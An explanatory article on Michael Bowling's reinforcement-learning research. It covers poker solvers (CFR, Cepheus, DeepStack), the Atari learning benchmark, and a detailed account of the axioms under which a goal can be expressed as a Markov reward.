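# Michael Bowling on the reward hypothesis and the Alberta Plan for AI

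## Who is Michael Bowling, and what did his work on games show?

Michael Bowling is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada. He works on reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Outside his field, he is known mostly for his work on poker. Programs from his research group have beaten professionals at two forms of the game, and in 2015 one of the group's programs came so close to perfect play that a lifetime of hands would not be enough to reliably tell the difference. He also led the work that turned old Atari video games into a standard test for learning programs. More recently, he worked out with John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney when a goal can be expressed as a reward. With Richard Sutton and Patrick Pilarski, he wrote the Alberta Plan, a research program for agents that never stop learning.

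Bowling has three degrees from Carnegie Mellon University, the last a doctorate in 2003, according to his University of Alberta staff page, *Michael Bowling, PhD*. He is a professor at Alberta, a fellow of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) and, according to CIFAR's *Michael Bowling*, the holder of a chair under Canada's national AI strategy. In 2017 the London AI company DeepMind opened its first research office outside Britain in Edmonton, led by Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski. All three kept their professorships, and a group of Bowling's poker co-authors joined them. The office lasted about five years. According to Global News' *DeepMind confirms AI research office closing in Edmonton* (2023), the company found that it took far more resources to run than its other foreign sites, which were in Google's own buildings. Amii's profile page, *Michael Bowling*, is out of date and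 still lists him as holding a post at DeepMind in Edmonton.

### Learning against someone who is also learning

When a program plays poker, the program is the agent, and its environment is everything it has to deal with, including the deck, the rules and the opponent. At each turn the agent receives an observation (its own cards, the cards on the table, the opponent's last bet) and picks an action (fold, call or raise). It also receives a reward, a single number, which here is zero until the hand ends and then equals the chips won or lost. The observations and actions so far make up its history, and its policy is the rule for how it acts given that history. Game theorists call a policy a strategy, and in poker a good one has to involve chance, because an opponent can easily read a player who always bluffs or never does.

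Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment follows fixed rules. An opponent who learns breaks that assumption, because the policy that works best now may work poorly once the opponent adapts. Bowling studied this problem in his doctoral work with the roboticist Manuela Veloso, and in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, Bowling and Veloso (2002) describe it as learning a moving target.

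They wanted a learner to find a best reply if the other players settle on fixed policies, and to settle eventually on a policy of its own. Bowling reviewed the existing methods in his thesis, *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations* (2003), and found that each achieved one of these goals but not the other. Q-learning, the usual single-agent method, finds a best reply to a fixed opponent, but it ordinarily learns non-random policies. Two Q-learners therefore cannot settle in rock-paper-scissors, where the only stable play is a random mix. Another method, Minimax-Q, does settle on the mix, but keeps playing it even against someone who throws rock nearly every time.

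Bowling and Veloso's remedy was a rule called "win or learn fast". The learner keeps adjusting its policy in whatever direction raises its expected payoff, taking large steps when it is losing and small ones when it is winning. It is winning if its current policy earns more against the opponent's current play than a Nash equilibrium policy would. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. The reasoning is that a player who is ahead should expect the opponent to change strategy soon, and so should not commit too heavily to what is working now. With a constant step size, the policies of two such learners can cycle forever. Bowling proved that with the variable step they converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games with two actions each, provided the steps are vanishingly small. For larger games, the support came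 from experiments.

Some of the motivation came from work with physical robots. Bowling had been on Carnegie Mellon's robot soccer teams, including the one that won the small-robot world championship in 1998. A later team of his was the first in the RoboCup competition to change its tactics by learning during a match.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

In two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average to any opponent, provided the two take equal turns as dealer. This makes an equilibrium worth computing, but the size of the game makes it difficult. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game with fixed bet sizes, has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Each is an "information set", a group of situations that the player cannot tell apart because they differ only in the opponent's hidden cards.

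Bowling's group made such games tractable in 2007 with a method called counterfactual regret minimization, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Regret is how much better a player would have done, in hindsight, by playing differently. Researchers already knew that if two players in such a game both drive their average regret toward zero, the averages of their strategies approach an equilibrium. But a full poker strategy is so large, and there are so many possible ones, that tracking regret for each is infeasible. The method instead tracks regret separately for each action at each information set. The paper's central theorem is that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive parts of these local regrets, so driving all the local regrets down drives the overall regret down too.

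The algorithm starts with any strategy, such as a uniformly random one, and plays it against itself. After each round, it calculates how much more or less each action at every information set would have been worth than what the current strategy earned there, and adds the difference to that action's running total. In the next round, it plays actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. If no total is positive, it chooses at random.

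Suppose that at one decision point, folding would have been worth −3 chips, calling 1 and raising 2. The random strategy earns the average, which is 0. The regrets are therefore −3, 1 and 2, so next time the program never folds, calls with probability 1/3 and raises with probability 2/3. Suppose the opponent then adapts, making calling worth 2 and raising −1. The program's current mix again earns 0, and the total regrets change as follows.

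| Action | Worth, round 1 | Total regret | Probability, round 2 | Worth, round 2 | Total regret | Probability, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | −3 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −6 | 0 |
| Call | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Raise | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | −1 | 1 | 1/4 |

The example leaves out the weighting that gives the method its name. The algorithm weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would have led to that point if the player had been trying to reach it. This keeps the regret totals accurate even at points the player's current strategy avoids. At the end, the program returns the average of all the strategies it has used. The bound on regret shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

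Even so, the full game was too big in 2007. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted the possible cards at each stage into ten groups of similar strength and treated every hand in a group alike. That cut the game to about 57 million information sets, and running two billion rounds on four processors took less than two weeks. The resulting strategy was nearly unbeatable in the simplified game, but they could not compute how it would fare against an opponent who exploited the simplification.

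### Polaris and Cepheus

Polaris was the program the group played against humans. In July 2007 it met the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in Vancouver for a $50,000 purse. *Stage set for a rematch as Polaris falls to poker professionals* (2007) reports that the score was level until the last of four sessions, which the humans won. A year later, in Las Vegas, Polaris faced a larger group of specialists. The Computer Poker Research Group (2008) reported three wins for Polaris, two losses and a draw, with the professionals $195,000 down in total. Polaris had been behind with two sessions left, and Bowling said afterwards, "It's hard to describe how good that felt" (Computer Poker Research Group, *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition*).

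That win proved fairly little about how good Polaris was in absolute terms. Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where the big blind is the forced bet that sets the stakes. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g. Zinkevich and colleagues calculated that a player with an edge of 10 mbb/g needs over a million hands to be 95% sure of finishing ahead, far more than were played in the match's six sessions.

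A better measure is exploitability, which is how much a strategy would lose, on average, to the opponent best placed to beat it. For a long time this looked impossible to compute for the full game, until members of the group found a shortcut in 2011. It gave them a target that did not depend on the particular opponent, and they reached it four years later. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, published in Science, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) presented a program called Cepheus. An extended account with the same title (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) added tests against older programs and human visitors to a website.

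Cepheus used CFR+, a variant of the algorithm devised by the Finnish programmer Oskari Tammelin. The main change is a small one: CFR+ resets a running total to zero whenever it falls below zero. In the table above, folding would stand at 0 after two rounds instead of −6, so if folding suddenly became the right move, the program would try it at once instead of waiting for the total to climb back above zero. CFR+ also goes through the entire game on every round, whereas earlier versions sampled parts of it. Compression cut the storage from 262 terabytes to about 11. The team ran CFR+ on 200 machines for 68.5 days, equivalent to some 900 years on a single processor core, and ended with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g.

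The claim that the game is "essentially solved" rests on that number. Bowling and colleagues imagined somebody playing 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands, always with the best possible counter-strategy. Luck moves the result of a single hand by around 5 big blinds, and it still moves the average over 61 million hands by about 0.64 mbb/g. If the counter-strategy wins less than roughly 1 mbb/g, the player has at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing the lifetime behind, which is the usual statistical threshold. The claim is weaker than an exact solution and covers only one two-player game, but its meaning is exact and anyone can check it. The calculation also showed that the dealer has the advantage, worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g.

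Cepheus made it possible to look back at the older programs, which taught probably the most useful lesson of the poker project. A program can beat strong opponents and improve from year to year, yet still have a large weakness that none of those opponents has found. The Polaris that beat the professionals in 2008 had an exploitability of 235 mbb/g, nearly a third of what a player loses by folding every hand, but it lost only about 22 mbb/g to Cepheus. The group's 2009 competition program lost even less to Cepheus, about 19 mbb/g, although its exploitability had risen to 441 mbb/g.

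Equilibrium play is not designed to profit from a weak opponent. In a paper on robust counter-strategies, part of the research behind Polaris, Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Bowling sought a compromise between exploiting an opponent and playing safely. They assumed that the opponent follows a predicted strategy with some fixed probability and otherwise plays as well as possible, then computed the best reply. Raising that probability increases both the potential profit and the risk.

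### DeepStack, Libratus and the problem of luck

Cepheus worked out its complete strategy before playing a hand. That approach was infeasible for no-limit hold'em, where players may bet any amount and the game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. DeepStack, a program that Bowling's group and Czech collaborators published in Science in 2017, instead computed its strategy during play. Sutton (2017) describes the method in *AITF Annual Report 2017*, written for the provincial research funder. At each turn, DeepStack uses regret minimization to solve the current situation afresh, looking only a limited number of moves ahead. At that limit, a neural network trained on randomly generated poker situations estimates what each possible private hand would be worth to each player.

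The estimate has to cover every possible hand because a poker position, unlike a chess position, can't be evaluated without knowing which hands each player might plausibly hold. What a bet reveals about a player's hand depends on what that player would have done with other cards. DeepStack carries the information about plausible hands from one decision to the next.

DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries. Eleven finished the 3,000 hands the team had asked for, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Overall, it won 492 mbb/g, about ten times the 50 that a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. Sutton reports that this is over four standard deviations from zero.

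Three thousand hands is a very small sample for judging a single opponent at no-limit, and the team could do so only with AIVAT, a technique that Neil Burch, Bowling and three others developed. AIVAT subtracts an estimate of how much luck contributed to each result. Suppose a program receives two aces and wins 900 chips. If a rough estimate puts aces at 700 chips better than the average deal, AIVAT counts the win as 200. It makes the same correction for every card that follows and for the program's own random choices, whose probabilities are on record, but not for the human's choices, because their probabilities are unknown. The corrections average out to zero over all possible deals, so a bad estimate removes less noise but adds no bias. In a match between people and a program, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%, so the same conclusion needed about 44 times fewer hands. Applied to DeepStack's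 match, it gave 486 mbb/g, almost the same margin as before the correction but now more than 20 standard deviations from zero.

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon, appeared at almost the same time. Sandholm had sat on Bowling's thesis committee. Libratus first computed a coarse strategy for a simplified version of the whole game, also by regret minimization. In the later betting rounds, it replaced that strategy with a finer one, which it computed during play through to the end of the hand without using a learned estimate. Overnight, it filled gaps in the coarse strategy that its opponents' bets had exposed.

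In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists in the two-player game and won by 147 mbb/g. DeepStack's margin was more than three times as large, but the comparison means little, because Libratus faced stronger opponents who had weeks to look for weaknesses and could share what they found. The Libratus match is therefore better evidence of superiority over the best humans. DeepStack showed that a learned estimate could replace most of the game tree in a game with hidden cards.

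Bowling and colleagues have since extended these ideas beyond poker. Factored-observation stochastic games, a formal model he helped develop, separate what all players see from what each player sees alone. A program needs this distinction to break a game into pieces as DeepStack does. Student of Games (2023) used one algorithm for chess, Go, poker and the detective game Scotland Yard. It beat the strongest openly available poker program, though specialized programs remained better at chess and Go. The Hanabi challenge, a 2020 paper that CIFAR lists among his main publications, proposed a cooperative card game as a test. Players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a few hints, so each has to work out why a partner chose a particular hint.

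### Atari

The Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare, Yavar Naddaf, Joel Veness and Bowling described in 2013, lets a program play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a console from the late 1970s. The program observes the screen, acts by using the joystick and its button, and receives the change in score as its reward. The designers wanted to test whether one agent could learn many games without special preparation for any of them. Bowling's ambitions were modest at first. "I just wanted to do RL research with this," he recalls in Amii's *The Untold Story of the Atari Benchmark* (2024). He stresses speed, because getting a result in a day or a week instead of a year lets researchers try many more ideas.

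The games platform became famous in February 2015, when DeepMind reported that a deep neural network trained by reinforcement learning had played Atari games at a human level. Sutton (2016), in *AITF Annual Report 2016*, notes that four of the authors and the platform had come from the Alberta laboratory.

Bowling's group then asked how much of that success was due to deep learning. Yitao Liang, Marlos Machado, Erik Talvitie and Bowling (2016) hand-built a set of simple features called Blob-PROST. The features record which colored blobs are on the screen and how far apart pairs of them are, both within one frame and from one moment to the next. Using these features, a linear learner, which only adds up weighted features, was competitive with DeepMind's original network. So a good part of the early result seems to have come from a few built-in assumptions about images, such as that objects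 matter wherever they appear and that short-term motion matters. The study did not rule out an advantage for deep learning, and later deep networks scored far higher than both.

A second problem was that the console has no source of randomness, so the same joystick moves from the same start always produce the same game. A program could score well by memorizing a sequence of moves without looking at the screen. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018), Machado, Bowling and four co-authors added "sticky actions", in which the environment ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one with probability 0.25, so the agent has to react to what happens. They also set reporting rules, because published results had stopped being comparable. Researchers should tune their settings on a few games and test on the rest. They should also report average performance at fixed points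 in training, rather than the best score the agent ever reached, as some had been doing.

Machado was Bowling's doctoral student, and their other well-known joint work, with Bellemare, is about what an agent can do before it has found any reward. An option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop following it, treated as a single extended action. Their "eigenoptions" are options derived from a mathematical description of how the environment's situations connect. Each one carries the agent a long way in one direction, so it explores more than it would by taking random steps. Bowling has supervised more than 30 young researchers, according to Amii. Martha White, whom he supervised with Dale Schuurmans, returned to Alberta as a professor in 2017. Bowling's recent papers have moved away from games. His 2025 papers listed in ML Anthology's *Bowling, Michael* include *Learning to Be Cautious*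 and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, whose co-authors include Abel and Dabney.

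## Under what conditions can a goal be written as a reward?

The games in Bowling's research have built-in rewards, such as chips in poker and the score in an Atari game. Most goals don't, so anyone who wants an agent to pursue one has to choose numerical rewards for it. The reward hypothesis is the claim that suitable rewards always exist. Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that maximizing expected total reward is a good way to think about "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". The expected total is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. McGill University's *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a set of lecture slides, credits the hypothesis to both Sutton and Michael Littman, a computer scientist who gave an online lecture on it in 2017.

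Reward in this sense is different from pleasure. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report on a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, Taha gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training to reach a later goal. The athlete's reward lies in the goal, regardless of how the training feels.

The hypothesis matters more when combined with a definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If every goal amounts to maximizing a reward, and intelligence is the computation that achieves goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. (The "reward is enough" hypothesis, which Sutton and three co-authors proposed in 2021, is a related but separate claim.)

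In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to find exactly when Sutton's claim holds. By "settling" the hypothesis, they mean listing the conditions that a goal has to meet, without declaring the hypothesis simply true or false. Two of the paper's four authors, David Abel and Will Dabney, had already shown with others in 2021 that some goals cannot be written as a Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the most recent observation and action. Markov rewards matter in practice because they suit a wide range of existing algorithms for planning and learning (Abel and Ho, 2026, *The syntax and semantics of goals*).

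### Making the claim precise

Sutton's sentence is informal, so the paper gives each phrase a mathematical meaning. A goal becomes a preference ordering over the histories an agent might go through. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the ordering must also cover gambles, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. The notation A ≿ B means gamble A is at least as good as gamble B, and A ~ B means they are equally good.

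This definition leaves out the environment. A goal determines which histories are desirable, and the environment limits which of them an agent can bring about. Bowling and colleagues defend this choice by going back to McCarthy. If a goal were a list of acceptable policies, an agent would only have to carry out one of them, which would require little intelligence. When the goal concerns histories, the agent has to work out which policy will lead to desirable ones.

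The next step is to rank policies. In a given environment, each policy produces a gamble over histories of any given length. One policy is at least as good as another if its gamble is at least as good at every length from some point onward. Suppose that each coffee adds 4 to a running total, each tea adds 1 and each day of work subtracts 1. Working for three days and then drinking coffee every day trails daily tea at first. The two are level on day five, with a total of 5 each, and the coffee policy is ahead from then on, so it is better. If two policies keep overtaking each other forever, this rule leaves them unranked. Abel and Ho call the rule a natural choice, but only one of several possible ones.

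The "cumulative sum" of rewards also needs a definition. Call one observation, together with the action that follows it, a transition. Each transition t has a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which sets how much everything after t counts. A history of three transitions is then worth

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

Bowling's former student Martha White proposed letting the discount, γ, vary by transition, which allows one formula to express the usual objectives of reinforcement learning. A constant γ below 1 gives the standard discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less. Setting γ to 0 at certain transitions divides experience into separate episodes, such as hands of poker. Setting γ to 1 everywhere gives a plain total. This also covers goals about average reward per step, because if one policy has a higher average than another, its total will eventually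 be higher and stay higher.

Bowling and colleagues take the phrase "well thought of" to mean that, for any goal, some reward and discount rank all policies exactly as the goal does. This reading is strict because a reward that picks out the best policy but puts the others in the wrong order would fail.

### The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found four conditions under which a person's preferences among gambles amount to maximizing the expected value of some number, called utility.

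| Axiom | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other. | A person may like coffee and tea equally, but may not have no view at all. |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. | Someone who prefers coffee to tea, and tea to work, prefers coffee to work. |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, at the same odds, does not change which is better. | Someone who prefers coffee to tea also prefers "heads coffee, tails work" to "heads tea, tails work", however biased the coin. |
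| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. | At some odds, a gamble between coffee and work is exactly as good as a certain tea. |

The completeness axiom is stronger than it may look, because it requires every pair of options to be comparable. Bowling and colleagues contrast indifference between an apple and a banana with justice and mercy, which may not be comparable at all. Many early readers doubted the theory because of another axiom, independence.

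Continuity provides a way to measure utility. Suppose coffee has a utility of 1 and work has a utility of 0. If a person is indifferent between being sure of getting tea and a gamble with a 40% chance of coffee and a 60% chance of work, then tea has a utility of 0.4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as with a temperature scale. Multiplying each utility by 5 and subtracting 1 gives 4 for coffee, 1 for tea and −1 for work, and these numbers represent the same preferences.

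Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that ranks options the same way (A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B)) and gives each gamble the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

The four axioms are already enough for a reward of some kind. After any history h, let the reward for the next transition t be the amount by which t raises the utility of the history so far:

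r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

When the agent adds up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total is the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. So if there are no restrictions on the reward, the hypothesis follows almost trivially. But the reward may then depend on everything that has happened. Suppose someone values a first coffee at 4 and any later coffee at 0. The reward for a coffee then depends on whether an earlier one appears anywhere in the history. An agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward, and so may an outside observer.

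### The fifth axiom

A Markov reward needs a further condition, and the idea behind it is fairly simple. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same transition t in front of both. The gap in utility between them should change only by a factor that depends on t:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Here t·A means that t happens first and A follows. But an axiom about preferences cannot mention utilities, which are what the theorem is supposed to produce. Bowling and colleagues get around this by turning the equation into a comparison of gambles. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives

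u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A).

Dividing by 1 + γ(t) makes the weights on each side add up to 1, so that they can serve as probabilities. Each side is now the expected utility of a gamble, and the equation holds exactly when the person is indifferent between the two gambles. The result is the axiom of temporal γ-indifference. Write p for the probability 1/(1 + γ(t)). Whatever A, B and t are, a gamble that gives t·A with probability p, and B otherwise, must be exactly as good as one that gives t·B with probability p, and A otherwise:

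p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A.

The axiom is easiest to understand when γ(t) = 1. One fair coin decides between "work, then coffee" and "tea", and another decides between "work, then tea" and "coffee". Both gambles give the same chances of work, coffee and tea. They differ only in which drink the work delays, so the axiom requires the person to be indifferent between them. When γ(t) = 0, the person is indifferent between t·A and t·B for every A and B, so nothing that happens after t matters.

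The goal of having one coffee fails this test. After a first coffee, a second is no better than stopping, so the gap between "coffee" and "nothing" shrinks from 4 to 0, which requires γ(coffee) = 0. But then nothing after a coffee could matter, and this person would still rather stop than go back to work, so no single value of γ(coffee) fits both preferences.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

The paper's main result is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward function r and a discount function γ such that the empty history has utility 0 and

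u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where u ranks gambles by expected utility, as before. In words, a history is worth the reward of its first transition plus the discounted worth of the rest. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the discounted sum defined earlier.

The proof is short. Suppose that the axioms hold. The first four supply a utility function, and choosing the zero point makes the empty history ε worth 0. Define the reward of a transition as its utility when it happens alone, r(t) = u(t). Now apply the fifth axiom with A = h and B = ε. Turning the indifference into an equation and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

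u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Since u(ε) = 0 and u(t) = r(t), this is the formula in the theorem.

In the other direction, suppose that the formula holds. The first four axioms follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. For any two histories h₁ and h₂, the formula also implies that

u(t·h₁) − γ(t)u(h₁) = r(t) = u(t·h₂) − γ(t)u(h₂).

Moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + γ(t) gives the fifth axiom for single histories, and averaging extends it to gambles.

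Suppose γ is 0.5 throughout, with r(work) = −1 and r(coffee) = 4. Work followed by coffee is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. Coffee followed by work is worth 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3.5, so this agent prefers coffee first. To check the fifth axiom, let t be work, A be coffee and B be work. The probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

- Left side: 2/3 × u(work·coffee) + 1/3 × u(work) = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3.
- Right side: 2/3 × u(work·work) + 1/3 × u(coffee) = 2/3 × (−1.5) + 1/3 × 4 = 1/3.

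The reward function is unique except for its scale. Doubling every reward leaves the goal unchanged, but adding a constant to every reward can change it. If every reward in the example were 2 higher, work would earn +1, and the agent would prefer working to stopping.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that the reward hypothesis, which they read as a claim about policies, holds if and only if the five axioms do, but their theorem is about gambles over histories. The step from axioms to reward is sound, but the converse is less secure, because their rule compares policies only over histories of equal length. Suppose someone always chooses the gamble with the longer expected history and uses total reward only to break ties. This person violates continuity, because even a tiny chance of a longer history outweighs any reward. But when the lengths are equal, only the tie-break matters, so an ordinary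 undiscounted reward still ranks this person's policies correctly.

### Building a reward from preferences

The theorem guarantees that a reward exists, and the paper includes an algorithm for finding it. The algorithm needs answers to questions of the form "which of these two gambles is better?" and assumes that the answers satisfy all five axioms.

It first lists the empty history, each transition on its own, and each transition repeated twice, and sorts them from worst to best. For each entry, it then searches for the break-even gamble, the mixture of the worst and best entries that is exactly as good as that entry. An entry's utility is the empty history's break-even probability of the worst entry minus the entry's own. The numbers for the agent in the example are as follows.

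| History | Break-even probability of the worst outcome | Utility | Utility × 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, work | 1 | −1/5 | −1.5 |
| Work | 14/15 | −2/15 | −1 |
| Nothing | 4/5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee | 4/15 | 8/15 | 4 |
| Coffee, coffee | 0 | 4/5 | 6 |

The utilities of the single transitions are the rewards. They match the original −1 and 4 once the unit is changed. The discount comes from the repeated transitions. Since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), Bowling and colleagues calculate

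γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

For work this is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, as it should be. The formula fails for a transition with zero reward because it divides by zero. In that case, any history h with nonzero utility can replace the repeat, giving γ(t) = [u(t·h) − u(t)]/u(h).

With n possible transitions, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as n log n, which is efficient by the standards of computer science. But n counts every combination of observation and action, and with Atari screens as observations, no program could list them all. The algorithm's questions also cover only histories of at most two transitions. It uses the axioms to infer preferences over longer histories, so if a person's real preferences violate the axioms, the resulting reward may be wrong in ways the questions would not reveal.

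### When the designer holds the goal

So far the agent has been pursuing its own goal, with a reward it can compute from its own observations. Bowling and colleagues call this kind of goal subjective. In practice, the goal usually belongs to a designer, who sends rewards to a separate agent and may see things the agent does not. The paper calls this kind of goal objective. The five axioms then apply to the designer's preferences over the designer's own histories, and the theorem still holds.

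In the paper, the designer applies the discounts before sending rewards, so the agent only has to add up what it receives. The designer could instead send a reward and a discount at each step. In the example, an agent that works and then has coffee receives −1 and then 2, for a total of 1. The reward for coffee is 2 instead of 4 because the earlier work halves the value of what follows. The reward the agent receives for coffee therefore depends on what came before it, although the designer's underlying reward function does not.

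This arrangement also allows some goals that require memory. A designer who wants the agent to have one coffee can record whether it has already had one and include that record in each of their own observations. The reward then depends only on the designer's latest observation. An agent that sees only the coffee in front of it could not compute this reward itself.

### What the paper added to earlier work

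Two earlier papers had tried to derive reward from axioms about preferences, as utility theory derives utility. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, added three axioms about planning over time to the four classical ones. One of them, dynamic consistency, means roughly that taking an action does not change which later plan is better. The paper mainly challenged the usual practice of using one fixed discount for everything.

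Pitis's example is a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying forever on the low path has a utility of 100, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the high path 50. The walker can jump down a level but never climb back up. A fixed discount with one reward for each kind of move can't reproduce these values together with reasonable ones for routes that switch paths. With γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the other routes make the low path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Pitis concluded that the discount should be able to vary with the state and action, and even to exceed 1 at times, as long as rewards are still discounted in the long run. A fixed discount can still reproduce the value of the best policy, but it may give other policies the wrong values.

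Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, came closer to the later theorem. They too extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to sequences of decisions, and found conditions under which a Markov reward exists. But they assumed that the current state and action determine the odds of what comes next. Bowling and colleagues dropped that assumption by defining goals over observations and actions, so their result also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, as a poker player does.

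They also showed how their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, relates to two of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's axioms. "Additivity" means that replacing one opening stretch of history with another never changes a comparison between gambles, and it corresponds to γ = 1. "Memoryless" means that A ≿ B exactly when t·A ≿ t·B, so putting the same transition in front of two futures never changes which is better. Bowling and colleagues state that Memoryless is equivalent to their axiom if γ may be any number from zero up, including numbers above 1. However, their proof assumes that γ is greater than zero, and the equivalence fails at zero. If nothing after t matters, then t·A and t·B are equally good even when A is better than B. Temporal γ-indifference therefore allows a transition that ends an episode, which Memoryless rules out.

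## Do real goals meet these conditions, and what follows for AI alignment?

The theorem would matter little in practice if most goals people care about broke one of the five axioms, and many seem to. Researchers have given examples of goals that depend on the past, set hard limits, avoid risk or balance several things at once. Bowling and colleagues discuss most of these. Their reply works well for goals that depend on the past, because the designer can keep a record of the past. Other goals break one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and keeping a record does not fix that.

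### Goals that depend on the past

The best-known counterexample comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). It has two states and two actions, and the goal is to take a different action in each state. For example, an agent might walk through a left room and then a right room, pressing a red or a blue button in each. A Markov reward has to give each button in the right room a fixed number, whichever button the agent pressed in the left room. If blue gets the higher number, an agent that pressed blue on the left gets more reward by pressing blue again. If the numbers are equal, the agent has no reason to press a different button.

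This goal breaks the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under that axiom, what happens first can only scale the gap between two futures:

u(red·blue) − u(red·red) = γ(red)[u(blue) − u(red)]

u(blue·blue) − u(blue·red) = γ(blue)[u(blue) − u(red)].

The goal makes the first line positive and the second negative. The bracket is the same in both, so one of the discounts would have to be negative, and the axiom doesn't allow that. As with the goal of having one coffee, the designer can fix this by recording the first press and making the reward for the second depend on it.

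Goals that no Markov reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

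They also gave an odder example, in which the agent's first action keeps it in the left state forever, but the goal still specifies what it should do in the right state. No reward can make one policy better than another if they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce identical histories, so by their definition the policies are equally good. That seems fair for this example, but under that definition a goal can't concern what an agent would or could have done.

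Some sensible instructions concern what an agent could do, not just what it does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent need not go back, so you can't tell from a history of its actions whether it obeyed. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express such a task in any one environment, but that no single reward does so in all of them, except in trivial cases. To write the reward for a particular environment, the designer would have to work out in advance which states have a way back, and reinforcement learning is supposed to make that kind of detailed knowledge unnecessary.

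### Hard limits

A self-driving taxi might have to carry as many passengers as possible while keeping its average risk below some level. Researchers formalize this as maximizing the expected total of one reward, r₁, while keeping the expected total of another, r₂, at zero or above. Bowling and colleagues use an environment where the agent twice chooses between left (L) and right (R).

| History | Total r₁ | Total r₂ |
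|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Any gamble that meets the limit is better than any that doesn't. Among those that meet it, the one with more r₁ is better.

Let A be an equal chance of RL and RR, and let B be LL for certain. A averages 0.5 on r₁ and 0 on r₂, so it meets the limit. B scores −1 on r₂ and fails, so A is better. If each is mixed half-and-half with RR, the mixture with A averages 0.25 on r₁ and 0.5 on r₂, and the mixture with B averages 0.5 on r₁ and 0 on r₂. Both mixtures meet the limit, but the one with B earns more r₁, so the preference reverses, which violates the independence axiom.

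Continuity also fails, although the paper's example has a slip. It uses RR as the option that breaks the limit, but RR meets the limit. The example works with LR instead. If A is the same as before and B is an equal chance of LR and RR, which averages 0 on both rewards, then A is better than B, and B is better than LR. But any mixture of A and LR that gives LR a nonzero chance breaks the limit, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

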